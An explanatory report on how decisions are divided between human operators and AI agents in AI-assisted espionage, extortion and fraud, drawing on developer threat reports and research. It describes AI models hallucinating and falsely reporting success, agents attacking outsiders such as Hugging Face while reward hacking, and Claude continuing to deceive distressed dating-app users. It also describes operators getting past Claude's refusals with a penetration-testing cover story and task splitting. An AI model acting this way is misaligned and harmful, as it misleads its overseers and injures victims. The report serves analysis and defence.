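# Who chooses the targets and goals in AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud

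## The decisions in a campaign, and how outsiders learn who made them

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Since 2025, criminals, state-backed spies and political activists have used agents to carry out cyberattacks and fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers abuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, the AI carried out or coordinated the attack rather than just answering a hacker's questions. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

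That division of labour matters for deciding who is to blame for an attack. It also matters for AI safety, where one question is whether a system able to run an attack might come to choose the victim or the purpose itself. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. A misaligned agent with its own goals would not need a criminal to choose its targets. The evidence is easy to misread, partly because people can confuse an AI carrying out an attack with an AI deciding on it, and partly because much of what the public knows comes from the companies that sell the models.

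### The decisions in one theft

Suppose three people try to make money by stealing customer records from an online shoe shop, using an AI agent for the technical work. Together they are the operator, meaning the person or group running an attack or fraud with the help of AI. Their objective, or the purpose of the campaign, is money. A foreign intelligence service might want the same records for information, and an activist might want them for publicity.

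Target selection is the choice of which organisation or person to attack or defraud, such as this shop rather than the florist or the hospital. Once the agent is inside the shop's network, someone or something has to choose which systems and data to go after, such as the customer records, the payroll or the manager's mail. Escalation decisions move the campaign to a more harmful stage, for example from looking at the shop's systems to breaking in, or from copying the records to threatening to publish them. The operators also need a way to profit. They can sell the records, demand a ransom (and choose the amount) or use the records to defraud the shop's customers. Finally, someone has to decide when to stop, which might be after one payment, after ten shops, or when the police start investigating.

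The operators can hand any of these decisions to the agent and keep the others, or they can hand over part of a decision. If the agent ranks forty databases by value and one of the three people types "yes" half a minute later, that person formally made the decision, but the agent did most of the choosing.

Counting the techniques used in an attack does not show who made these decisions. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched 13,873 observed actions from 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that security analysts use to classify attackers' techniques. Every action fitted somewhere in the catalogue, but it has no entry for an agent selecting targets autonomously or running a whole attack from end to end. The group behind a 2025 espionage campaign received the highest possible risk score while using 30 techniques, about as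 many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used. The group differed in how it had arranged for an agent to chain the techniques together, which a list of techniques does not record.

### Four ways a victim comes to be chosen

An AI agent can pick a victim for quite different reasons, so labeling target selection "human" or "AI" is too coarse. The cases from 2025 and 2026 can be sorted by four such reasons.

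| How the victim is chosen | What people supplied | In the shoe-shop example |
|---|---|---|
| A human names it | The victim | The operators tell the agent to take this shop's customer records |
| A human gives a selection rule and the agent picks | A description of a class of victims | The operators ask for records from any small online shop in the country, and the agent settles on this one |
| The agent picks an outsider as a means to an assigned task | A task that does not mention the outsider | Told to get the shop's records, the agent breaks into the company that hosts the shop's website, because that brings the records within reach |
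| The agent picks in pursuit of a strategic goal of its own | Nothing that accounts for the choice | The agent breaks into a computing company that has no bearing on the theft, to keep copies of itself running, and works towards the same end when other people give it other jobs |

An assigned goal is one that a person, a prompt or a test gives to the AI. An instrumental goal is one the AI pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. In the example, getting into the hosting company is an instrumental goal, because without the order to steal the shop's records, the agent would have no reason to go near the host. A strategic goal of the AI's own is one that nobody assigned, that outlasts a single task and that guides the system's choices across situations. It would remain even without the order. To form one plan, such a goal would also have to be coherent, meaning consistent over time,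 across different wordings of a request and across copies of the model. A single incident can hardly establish that.

When an agent attacks someone nobody mentioned, people often suspect reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by a route its designers did not intend. For example, a model might find the answer key and copy it. If the key is on another company's server, that company becomes a victim of the agent's attempt to do well on a test. Such an agent is misaligned in its means, though its only aim may still be the score somebody asked for. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, even though nobody had named it as a target.

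The four categories are not sharply separated. A selection rule can be as narrow as a list of ten shops or as broad as "find companies worth robbing". Under the broad rule, the agent makes nearly all the choices, though a person still sets the class of target and the purpose. Sorting a case into a category also doesn't settle who made the other decisions. The operators may name the shop and let the agent choose the data, the ransom and when to demand it.

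### What a system can do and what it is inclined to do

A successful attack is good evidence that an agent can attack, but it doesn't show whether the agent would do so unprompted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Under that definition, someone can establish that an agent would succeed at robbing a shoe shop without learning under what circumstances it would try.

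Ability and propensity also need to be measured differently. In the standard statistical model of ability, the chance of success on a task rises as ability exceeds the task's difficulty, so more ability is always better. For propensities, Romero and colleagues instead give each test item a lower and an upper bound on a scale from −3 to +3. A system is expected to choose correctly only if its tendency lies between them. On a risk-aversion item, for instance, a system can fail by being too reckless or too timid. A high ability score therefore doesn't show where a system falls on such a scale.

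Instruments of this kind are new. Romero and colleagues released test items for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and the need for power, and had a second model rate the items without seeing the intended bounds. It recovered both bounds exactly for 30.5 percent of 8,374 items and came within one level on both for 83.2 percent. These results are a check on the test, not an estimate of any AI system's propensities. A tendency to seek risk or power also falls well short of a strategic goal, which requires an object and some persistence in pursuing it.

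Language models that are similarly skilled can differ in how harmfully they act. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), models carried out crimes in a simulated world. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 executed each turn almost equally well, but differed widely in what the paper calls their propensity to over-harm.

Most criminal cases give limited evidence of what an AI agent is inclined to do. If the operators name a shoe shop as the target and the agent robs it, the episode shows that the agent was able to do so and did not refuse. It does not show what the agent would have done if left to itself. The absence of any sign of a private goal is also weak reassurance, because a human had already supplied a goal, a victim and a reason to carry on.

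### What a developer's threat report rests on

Outsiders usually learn about these campaigns from threat reports, in which an AI developer describes abuse of its own service. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, attribute it to someone where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They work from data that passes through the developer's own service: users' prompts, account records, and the agent's tool calls (logged requests to run a command or open a page).

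Providers' logs are valuable evidence of who decided what. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay comparing six sources of evidence, rates them as the clearest and most detailed, because a provider can see exactly what a user asked the model to do. The provider can find the message in which somebody typed the shoe shop's name, while a forensic team investigating at the shop afterwards may find it hard to tell whether AI was involved at all.

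A log of prompts doesn't record why the operators typed them. The operators' meetings and any orders from above don't appear in the log unless someone pastes them in. In Anthropic's account of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, reused templates and standing instructions showed that the planning was mostly complete before the operator sent Claude the first prompt. The objective and targets are chosen earliest in a campaign, so those are the decisions a log is most likely to miss.

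A developer's logs also omit work done with other models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) acknowledges that the company could see only the use of Claude, and that it inferred even the AI's share of the work from the tempo of activity and the volume of requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language users, banned for phishing and malware work, who had researched whether DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's model, could read web pages and draw up a list of people to email. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model. If they did, and then brought the list to a second service, that service's logs would show a human supplying names that an AI had picked. So when a developer reports that people chose the victims, the safest reading is that its own model did not choose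 them in the sessions the developer could see.

A refusal can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI learned of this only because the user came back. For scams, OpenAI's main evidence is what the scammers typed, and it says it cannot verify their claims about victims and takings.

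The published cases from Anthropic and from Guru and colleagues also can't be used to estimate how often criminals leave target selection to an agent, because of how the cases were chosen. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 of the banned accounts, chosen because the investigators had enough detail to classify what the users did.

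The company that chooses which cases to publish also has an interest in how people read them. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* describes a security profession divided between those who learn from such reports and those who dismiss them as marketing. The company can benefit from a story of an agent doing the work of a whole team, because it advertises the product, and from a story in which humans made every important choice, because it puts the blame on the customer. These motives do not make a report false, but they are reasons to prefer a quoted instruction or a logged approval to a general statement about autonomy.

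### Evidence from outside the logs

Investigators can fill some of the gaps when they get access to the attacker's own machine. Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, got this access when an attacker's agent started a file server in its own home directory and exposed the whole working environment to the internet. The researchers could read session logs and configuration files and see how the attacker combined several AI platforms. Andy Piazza, a director at Unit 42, told IT Brew that the files included the instructions the attacker gave the models. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek, so a report based only on Claude or ChatGPT logs would have missed most of the attack.

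*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* mentions two similar finds. The security company Gambit Security recovered an attacker's standing instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, along with the file that set the agent's permissions. Check Point Research used a malware developer's exposed documents to reconstruct how the malware was made. Files like these can show whether the operator wrote down a victim's name or a rule for selecting victims, regardless of which company's model read it. But they come from attackers who made mistakes, so careful intelligence services are probably under-represented. They also do not record conversations between people.

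Other investigators combine sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini, Google's AI model, as well as the company's work for breached organisations and its own research. The group can therefore see the victim's side of an attack, which a developer relying on its own logs cannot.

Full transcripts from tests of models are the best evidence on whether an agent picked a victim without being told to. The testers wrote the assigned goal, so they know what it left out. They can follow every command, and often the model's written reasoning, up to the point where an outsider's name first appears. They can also rerun the test with one instruction changed, which nobody can do with a real crime. But a test may be artificial, a model may recognise that it is being tested, and a developer that publishes only extracts can choose what to show,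 as it can in a threat report.

A model's later explanation of its actions is a poor substitute for the transcript. When *VirtualCrime* questioned its models after the simulated crimes, both Claude models refused at high rates under the stronger framings, although one had been far more willing than the other to do excessive harm.

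## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code. Its investigators concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which they labelled GTG-1002, was using the coding agent to break into computer networks and steal information. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat puts the number at four. The company banned accounts over ten days as it found them, and published a report on the campaign in November.

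Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack that AI carried out largely without human intervention. People were much more involved in an extortion case the company had described a few months earlier. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people still chose which organisations to attack, and Anthropic described in unusual detail what else they approved.

### Who was behind it and what they wanted

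Anthropic attributes the campaign to China with high confidence. Logan Graham, who leads the company's research team on dangerous model capabilities, explained why under oath at a December 2025 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The evidence included the network the group used to hide its location, victims that matched known Chinese targets, and the operators' Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks and national holidays. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave a similar list in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* and said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

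MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". Every technique in the entry cites the same source, so the entry adds little independent confirmation.

The group's objective is harder to establish than its targets. Klein thought the targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security, which suggests intelligence gathering. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, was less sure. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have built its own system in private, and that using a closely watched American model suggested it wanted the US government to notice. Graham's testimony gives some reasons to doubt this. The group hid its traffic and spread its work over many accounts, which is odd behaviour for anyone seeking publicity, and Graham said it chose Claude because American models were better.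 (He also used that explanation to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, a policy Anthropic favours.) If Saade is right, the objective was a political display, but people set the objective in either case.

### Who decided what in each phase

The group built a software framework that tracked each attack, gave Claude its tasks and passed the results to the next stage. Several copies of Claude Code worked inside it at once, mostly with security tools that anyone can download. Anthropic divides the operation into six phases.

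The campaign began when an operator typed in a target, which according to Graham could be an organisation or its network. The framework then had Claude work on several targets in parallel. Anthropic describes Claude's part in this opening phase as minimal, and says in its shorter summary that the human operators chose the targets.

In the next phase, reconnaissance, Claude catalogued the target's systems and looked for weak points with almost no guidance. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the internal network and identified the high-value systems, including databases. It then reported back. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not try to exploit the weaknesses it had found until a human had reviewed the results.

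In the third phase, Claude studied a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and drew up a report with recommendations. A human operator read the report and approved the break-in, but this decision to escalate came rather late. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude had already tested its code and confirmed from the responses that the attack would work, so the operator was deciding whether to go from a successful test to a full intrusion.

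Once inside, Claude collected usernames, passwords and digital certificates, worked out which systems they opened, and used them to move further into the network. It is unclear whether a person approved each move or only the riskiest ones, because Anthropic's account is not quite consistent. In its general description, operators authorised the use of stolen credentials to move between systems, but in its description of this phase, they reviewed the credentials and authorised access only to "particularly sensitive systems". Claude chose its route between the other systems, which Anthropic calls "self-directed targeting". Claude therefore chose some of the targets itself, but only within an organisation that a person had already picked.

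Anthropic found that Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, the operators directed Claude to query databases, extract information, work out what was proprietary and sort it by intelligence value. In Anthropic's example, Claude also identified the most powerful user accounts, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results. An operator then reviewed the findings and approved the final list of what to take.

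The sixth phase, documentation, ran throughout the attack. Claude kept records of the systems, credentials and data it had found, so that operators could resume an interrupted attack or pass it to a colleague. There is some evidence that the group handed its continuing access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

In its summary, Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. The human operators chose the victim, decided whether to break in, made at least some of the decisions about stolen credentials and had the final say on what to take. Claude decided where to look and what was worth showing them. The operators could reject anything on Claude's list of valuable data, but they would have had trouble asking for a database that Claude had left off the list.

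### What the 80 to 90 per cent figure measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and that people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. Accounts differ on what the first figure is a percentage of. In the full report it is a share of "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps of an intrusion, while in the summary it is a share of "the campaign". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it was a share of the work that had previously required humans, but in his written statement he described it as a share of the campaign's tasks. The differences matter because choosing victims and setting the objective are part of a campaign but are not tactical work, so a figure for tactical work excludes those decisions.

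The main evidence for the estimate is the speed of the activity. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could do by hand. (The summary first gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.) Claude also took in much more data than it wrote out as text, which Anthropic treats as a sign that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a reader. Both observations are good evidence that nobody was typing the individual commands, but they are weaker evidence for a particular percentage, and Anthropic did not publish the calculation.

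The report also gives timings for two stretches of work, which allow a rough check.

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share of the combined time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 0.8 to 14 per cent |
| Extracting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1.4 to 14 per cent |

The ends of these ranges come from unlikely pairings of review time and job length. The operator's share is 0.8 per cent if a two-minute review goes with a job that took Claude four hours, and 14 per cent if a ten-minute review goes with a job that took one hour. If short reviews went with short jobs and long reviews with long ones, the share was about 3 to 5 per cent in both examples.

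That is well below Anthropic's overall estimate of 10 to 20 per cent for human effort. Both estimates can be right, because the examples leave out the choice of targets and any checking that operators did at other times. An hour of an agent's time is also not equivalent to an hour of a person's, since the agent may spend some of it waiting for a scan to finish.

The percentages probably also leave out the largest human contribution. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work. Someone had to connect Claude to the outside tools, set up servers and make sure that the steps ran in the right order. An estimate based on the pace of requests to Claude can't account for that preparation. The preparation largely explains how the same campaign could run "literally with the click of a button", as Klein told the *Wall Street Journal*,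 and also require "a ton of human work", in the words of CyberScoop's headline.

Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Such a manager is only one of eleven people but may decide which clients the team takes on and when it stops, so even an exact measure of effort would not measure control. A better way to compare control is to ask what would have changed if somebody else had made a given decision. A different list of targets would have led to attacks on different organisations, whereas a group using a different but equally capable model would probably have attacked the same organisations and perhaps copied different files.

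The comparison with a manager can also overstate the operators' control, since they had little in practice if they approved everything Claude proposed. Anthropic does not report how often they refused or redirected Claude, which would be the most useful number. In remarks to the *Journal* quoted by The Verge, Klein described operators saying "Yes, continue" and "Don't continue", and sometimes asking Claude whether it was sure about something that looked wrong. This suggests that they read at least some of the output critically.

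### Invented findings and the need for review

The operators had reason to be critical, because Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, which researchers call hallucination. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed. Anthropic considers hallucination an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to check the results before relying on them.

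Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. An agent can find out that a password doesn't work by trying to log in. But if it ranks a public document as a valuable secret, someone who knows the subject has to recognise the document. Human review was therefore most useful when the operators were deciding what to take. In Anthropic's example, they spent 5 to 20 minutes on that after Claude had worked for several hours, which is enough time to read a summary but hardly enough to check the data behind it. Unless the operators did more checking than the example shows, they accepted a good deal on trust, and Claude's mistakes could have influenced what the group stole even if Claude had no aim of its own.

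Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that hallucination could explain why so few of the 30 attempts succeeded. This is a reasonable guess but hard to test, because large technology companies and government agencies can be difficult targets for anyone, and Anthropic gives no success rate for human hackers attacking the same organisations.

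Claude's unreliable output could also explain the approval points. Graham testified that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several decisions. He did not say whether the group kept people there because Claude made mistakes or because the group wanted to stay in charge, and either motive would lead to the same design. If the mistakes were the main reason, a group with a more reliable model could drop most of the reviews and still choose every victim itself.

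### What the operators told Claude

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators lied to it. They said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping with defensive testing. Companies hire such firms to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, which is called a penetration test. A penetration test can use the same commands as a real attack, but the network's owner has agreed to the test. An agent that sees only its instructions and the network's responses cannot readily check whether the owner agreed.

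The group also divided the work into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate in isolation. Graham testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers used many accounts, with separate copies of the model performing parts of the attacks on different targets. The pattern was visible only when the parts were put together. Anthropic's monitoring connected them within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.

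It is not clear how complete this isolation was. One passage in Anthropic's report describes Claude itself breaking complex attacks into tasks for other copies of Claude. Claude also tracked operations over several days and documented them from beginning to end. A copy doing those jobs would have had access to much more than a fragment of an operation. For that copy, the false story about testing must have mattered more than the division of tasks, since a real penetration test can also involve captured passwords, movement through a network and a final report. Sorting a company's data by intelligence value fits the story less well, though testers hired to imitate spies might do it.

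Overall, the evidence indicates that Claude did not knowingly adopt the espionage objective. The operators told it to test defences, and the motive for stealing the data belonged to them and whoever had sent them. Anthropic describes no instance in which Claude attacked an organisation that the operators had not entered as a target, and Graham testified that the targets were consistent with their instructions. The trouble the group took over its cover story suggests that it expected Claude to refuse an honest request.

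### The dispute over Anthropic's report

The report irritated many security researchers, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations use to check whether the same attacker has been in their networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable, and that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. Murray, who works at the University of Melbourne, made the same complaint more mildly, pointing out that the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign.

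An offensive security specialist known as djnn wrote that very little of Anthropic's report was verifiable. In a post quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, djnn objected that the report did not name the attackers' tools, describe the information they took or explain how a security team could recognise an AI agent in its network. BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and received no answer, according to its article *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

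In reply, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. That may have protected many likely targets, but it did not let independent researchers check Anthropic's account.

Publishing the indicators would not have settled who made the decisions, because the address of an attacker's server can help confirm a break-in but can't show whether a person or a model picked the database. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, asked for more relevant evidence: prompts, code samples and failures. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders still did not know how often humans had to intervene, where the model had hallucinated or how reliable its output was. A month later, Graham testified about the approval points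 under oath. His testimony carries more weight than a press release would, but he was speaking for the same company about the same investigation.

Easterly also asked which tasks AI had really sped up compared with standard tools. This is probably the best objection to the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Hackers have used automatic scanners and password crackers for decades. If Claude starts a scanner that runs for an hour, an observer could credit that hour to the AI, although a human hacker would have left the same program running. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, granted that the attack may not have involved new methods but still thought the orchestration of existing ones was a critical development. That seems fair, and on that reading the novelty lay as much in the framework that people built as in the model.

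Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card dismissed the report as marketing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had its own commercial interest in open models, so neither side was disinterested. Some of the technical criticisms partly conflict. Beaumont thought the techniques were too ordinary to matter. Murray found much of the story unsurprising, but wondered how the hackers had got Claude Code to work more reliably than it usually did.

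The Stack compared Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published that October. Volexity had concluded that another group with suspected links to China was using language models. It published indicators of the attacks but had to infer the use of AI from signs such as their pace, their variety and some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic could observe the AI directly, so it was much better placed to say what people had approved, but it did not publish most of the underlying evidence.

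Anthropic later changed its practice and included indicators of compromise in its September 2026 report on misuse of Claude. According to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), security experts largely applauded the report, although it still gave no overall figures for the scale of misuse.

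## Extortion and fraud: choosing victims, prices and moments

The operators of the espionage campaign typed in each target because they wanted particular secrets. Criminals who want money can take it from almost anyone, so they have more reason to find victims through a scan or a sales pitch than to name them in advance. But they also have to decide how much to ask for and when, which spies rarely do.

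### Extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) came out in August, three months before the company's account of the espionage campaign. Its main case is GTG-2002, Anthropic's name for a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Security researchers call this style of attack "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which people describe a program and let an AI write it.

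Nobody seems to have drawn up that list of victims in advance. Claude scanned thousands of VPN gateways, which employees use to log in to an organisation's network from outside, and sorted the possible entry points by country and type of technology. Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic. In one of the simulated working notes it uses to illustrate the case, the operator first asked Claude to connect to several remote access points and identify the organisations behind them. The operator found a way in before learning whose network it was, which probably explains why religious institutions and a defence contractor could end up on the same list.

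The operator still had some influence over which vulnerable networks Claude entered. Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions at the start of a session, and the operator had filled it with preferred techniques, a cover story about authorised security testing and what Anthropic calls "target prioritization frameworks". These frameworks were in effect rules for choosing victims, but Anthropic did not publish them, so it is unclear whether they ranked victims by wealth, country, ease of entry or something else. The simulated notes also list several companies as abandoned and a government financial institution as the main focus, but they don't show whether the operator or Claude dropped the companies.

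Claude made more of the decisions once it was inside a network. According to Anthropic, it chose how to break in further, which data to copy and how to word the demands. The operator did not encrypt the victims' files, which ransomware gangs usually do, so the threat depended entirely on how damaging the stolen data would be.

Claude also helped set the ransoms by analysing stolen financial records. The demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more. The stolen files contained evidence of what a victim could pay, such as its cash holdings, and of what it would lose if the data came out, such as the findings of regulators' inspections. One simulated ransom note presents the sum as a fraction of the victim's potential losses. A human extortionist could do the same arithmetic, but would take a long time to read the accounts of 17 organisations, and a model can set a price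 for each one much faster.

Claude wrote "profit plans" as well. One simulated plan, for an organisation that relied on donors, lists four options: blackmail the organisation, sell its data, extort the major donors one by one, or combine these. It recommends starting with the organisation. The ransom notes named executives, quoted the victim's own figures and threatened it with its industry's regulations. They set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew if the victim delayed.

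The operator could accept or reject Claude's recommendations, but Anthropic does not report how often the operator changed a price, rejected a plan or sent a note as written. It also does not report how many victims paid, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude's prices were well chosen.

Anthropic has given two accounts of how much control Claude had. In its August report, it wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions". Jacob Klein told The Verge at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, when Anthropic compared the case with the newer espionage campaign, it wrote that humans had still been directing the extortion. Each account made whichever case Anthropic was announcing at the time look more novel, which is a reason to judge control by the decisions themselves.

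The two descriptions are mostly compatible. The operator wanted money, wrote the standing instructions and, in one simulated summary, told Claude to move on to the next victim when it had finished with the last. The decisions that Anthropic credits to Claude are mostly about how to rob a victim and how hard to press it, so calling them "strategic" is generous. But the operator may have directed Claude only loosely. According to the same summary, the operator had turned off the prompts in which Claude Code asks for permission to act, whereas the spies approved each break-in. On the published evidence, a person ran the operation, and Claude's advice probably determined much of what to take and how much to demand.

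### Why victims of mass fraud select themselves

An extortionist has to know whom to threaten, but when a fraudster sends the same email to a million people, nobody picks the individual victims. The operator picks a story and a market, such as English-speaking email users, and people then select themselves by replying.

Scam emails often tell a ridiculous story, and Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, explains why that may help the scammer. On a website that collected scam emails, 51 per cent of them mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent mentioned other West African countries, although many people already associated Nigeria with scams. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, pointed out that sending an email costs almost nothing, while every reply starts a long correspondence that takes work. An absurd story puts off most of the people who would otherwise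 reply, grow suspicious and drop out, taking up the scammer's time without bringing in any money.

Answering everyone who replies is profitable only if *dG* > (1 − *d*)*C*, where *d* is the share of repliers who would eventually pay, *G* is the net gain from each payer, and *C* is the cost of a conversation that ends without payment. This rearranges to *d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*). If one replier in a hundred would pay, the gain from that person has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failed conversation.

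Suppose a failed conversation costs $20 in labour and a successful one brings in $1,000 after costs. The scammer then needs about 2 per cent of repliers to pay. With invented numbers of replies, two emails might compare like this:

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| Repliers who would pay | 100 (1 per cent) | 60 (12 per cent) |
| Gain from those who pay | $100,000 | $60,000 |
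| Cost of the other conversations | $198,000 | $8,800 |
| Result | Loss of $98,000 | Profit of $51,200 |

The absurd email loses 40 people who would have paid and still does far better, because it also keeps away 9,460 who would not.

Herley's argument is a model that he had no scammers' accounts to test against. But it does not require scammers to understand the mathematics. They can arrive at the same email by trial and error, keeping the wording that makes money and dropping the rest.

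A language model changes the calculation because it can hold the conversations. If a failed conversation costs $1 instead of $20 and everything else stays the same, the plausible email makes $90,100 and the absurd one $59,560. The operator then has a reason to tell a believable story and draw in many more people. Herley noted that when an attack costs nothing, as with spam, attackers gain little by holding back. The additional victims become worth pursuing because talking to them is cheap, so neither the operator nor the AI has to pick them.

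### The fake dating apps

Anthropic found a fraud with this kind of economics in April 2026. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude, which ran the personas, handled roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

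The studio chose the market and the story, and users came to it by installing an app. It also decided in advance when to ask for money. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users refilled with coins sold in the app. The studio instructed Claude to move each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages, deflect requests for photos or video calls, and never disclose that it was automated.

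Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the payments were visible within any exchange, and that the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service. But the order to conceal the automation was at least a hint of the deception. In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but continued in character. This is evidence that Claude failed to refuse, but not that it had any purpose of its own in deceiving people.

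About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited to do things that Claude could not, such as appearing on live video. These workers had little to decide, because a weaker model from another provider proposed three replies for each matched user and the worker tapped one. The studio had already designed the script and the payments, so a human's presence in a conversation is weak evidence of who controlled the fraud.

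### Choosing a person and a moment

In targeted fraud, someone has to research people and decide who is worth the effort. In Herley's model, the attacker combines what they know about each person, such as address, employer and accounts, into a single score and pursues those who score high enough. Wealth alone doesn't make someone a good target, because the attacker also has to be able to get the money out.

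An AI can produce such a score. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a user of a Russian-language hacking forum who had Claude analyse stealer logs, records that malware copies from infected computers. Claude categorised the websites people visited, ranked their interests by how often they visited the sites and built a profile of each person. The malware had already determined the pool of possible victims, but the profiles could steer a criminal towards some of them. Anthropic describes no particular fraud that followed, so it is unknown who made the final choice or whether it matched Claude's ranking.

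Other criminals use AI only to help write their messages. The same report describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude as a "high EQ model" for writing emotionally intelligent messages in romance scams. A scammer could ask it to write compliments for a person they were already pursuing.

People who have worked in romance fraud can say more about who makes the decisions. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 were more senior or specialised. The scams they described begin with mass messages, often texts supposedly sent to the wrong number. The scammers then spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance before proposing a fraudulent cryptocurrency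 investment.

Such a scam starts as mass fraud and becomes targeted once somebody replies. A survivor from a compound in Myanmar recalled having to learn each person's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. The scammers looked for money and for signs that a person was susceptible, such as loneliness, and dropped people who were poor or persistently doubtful. Once a worker had gained a victim's trust, senior staff took over. They let victims make small early profits, sometimes with real withdrawals, before pressing them for larger sums.

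AI had become routine in the compounds, but it had not taken over these decisions. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers mostly used it to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies, which they copied and pasted into the chat.

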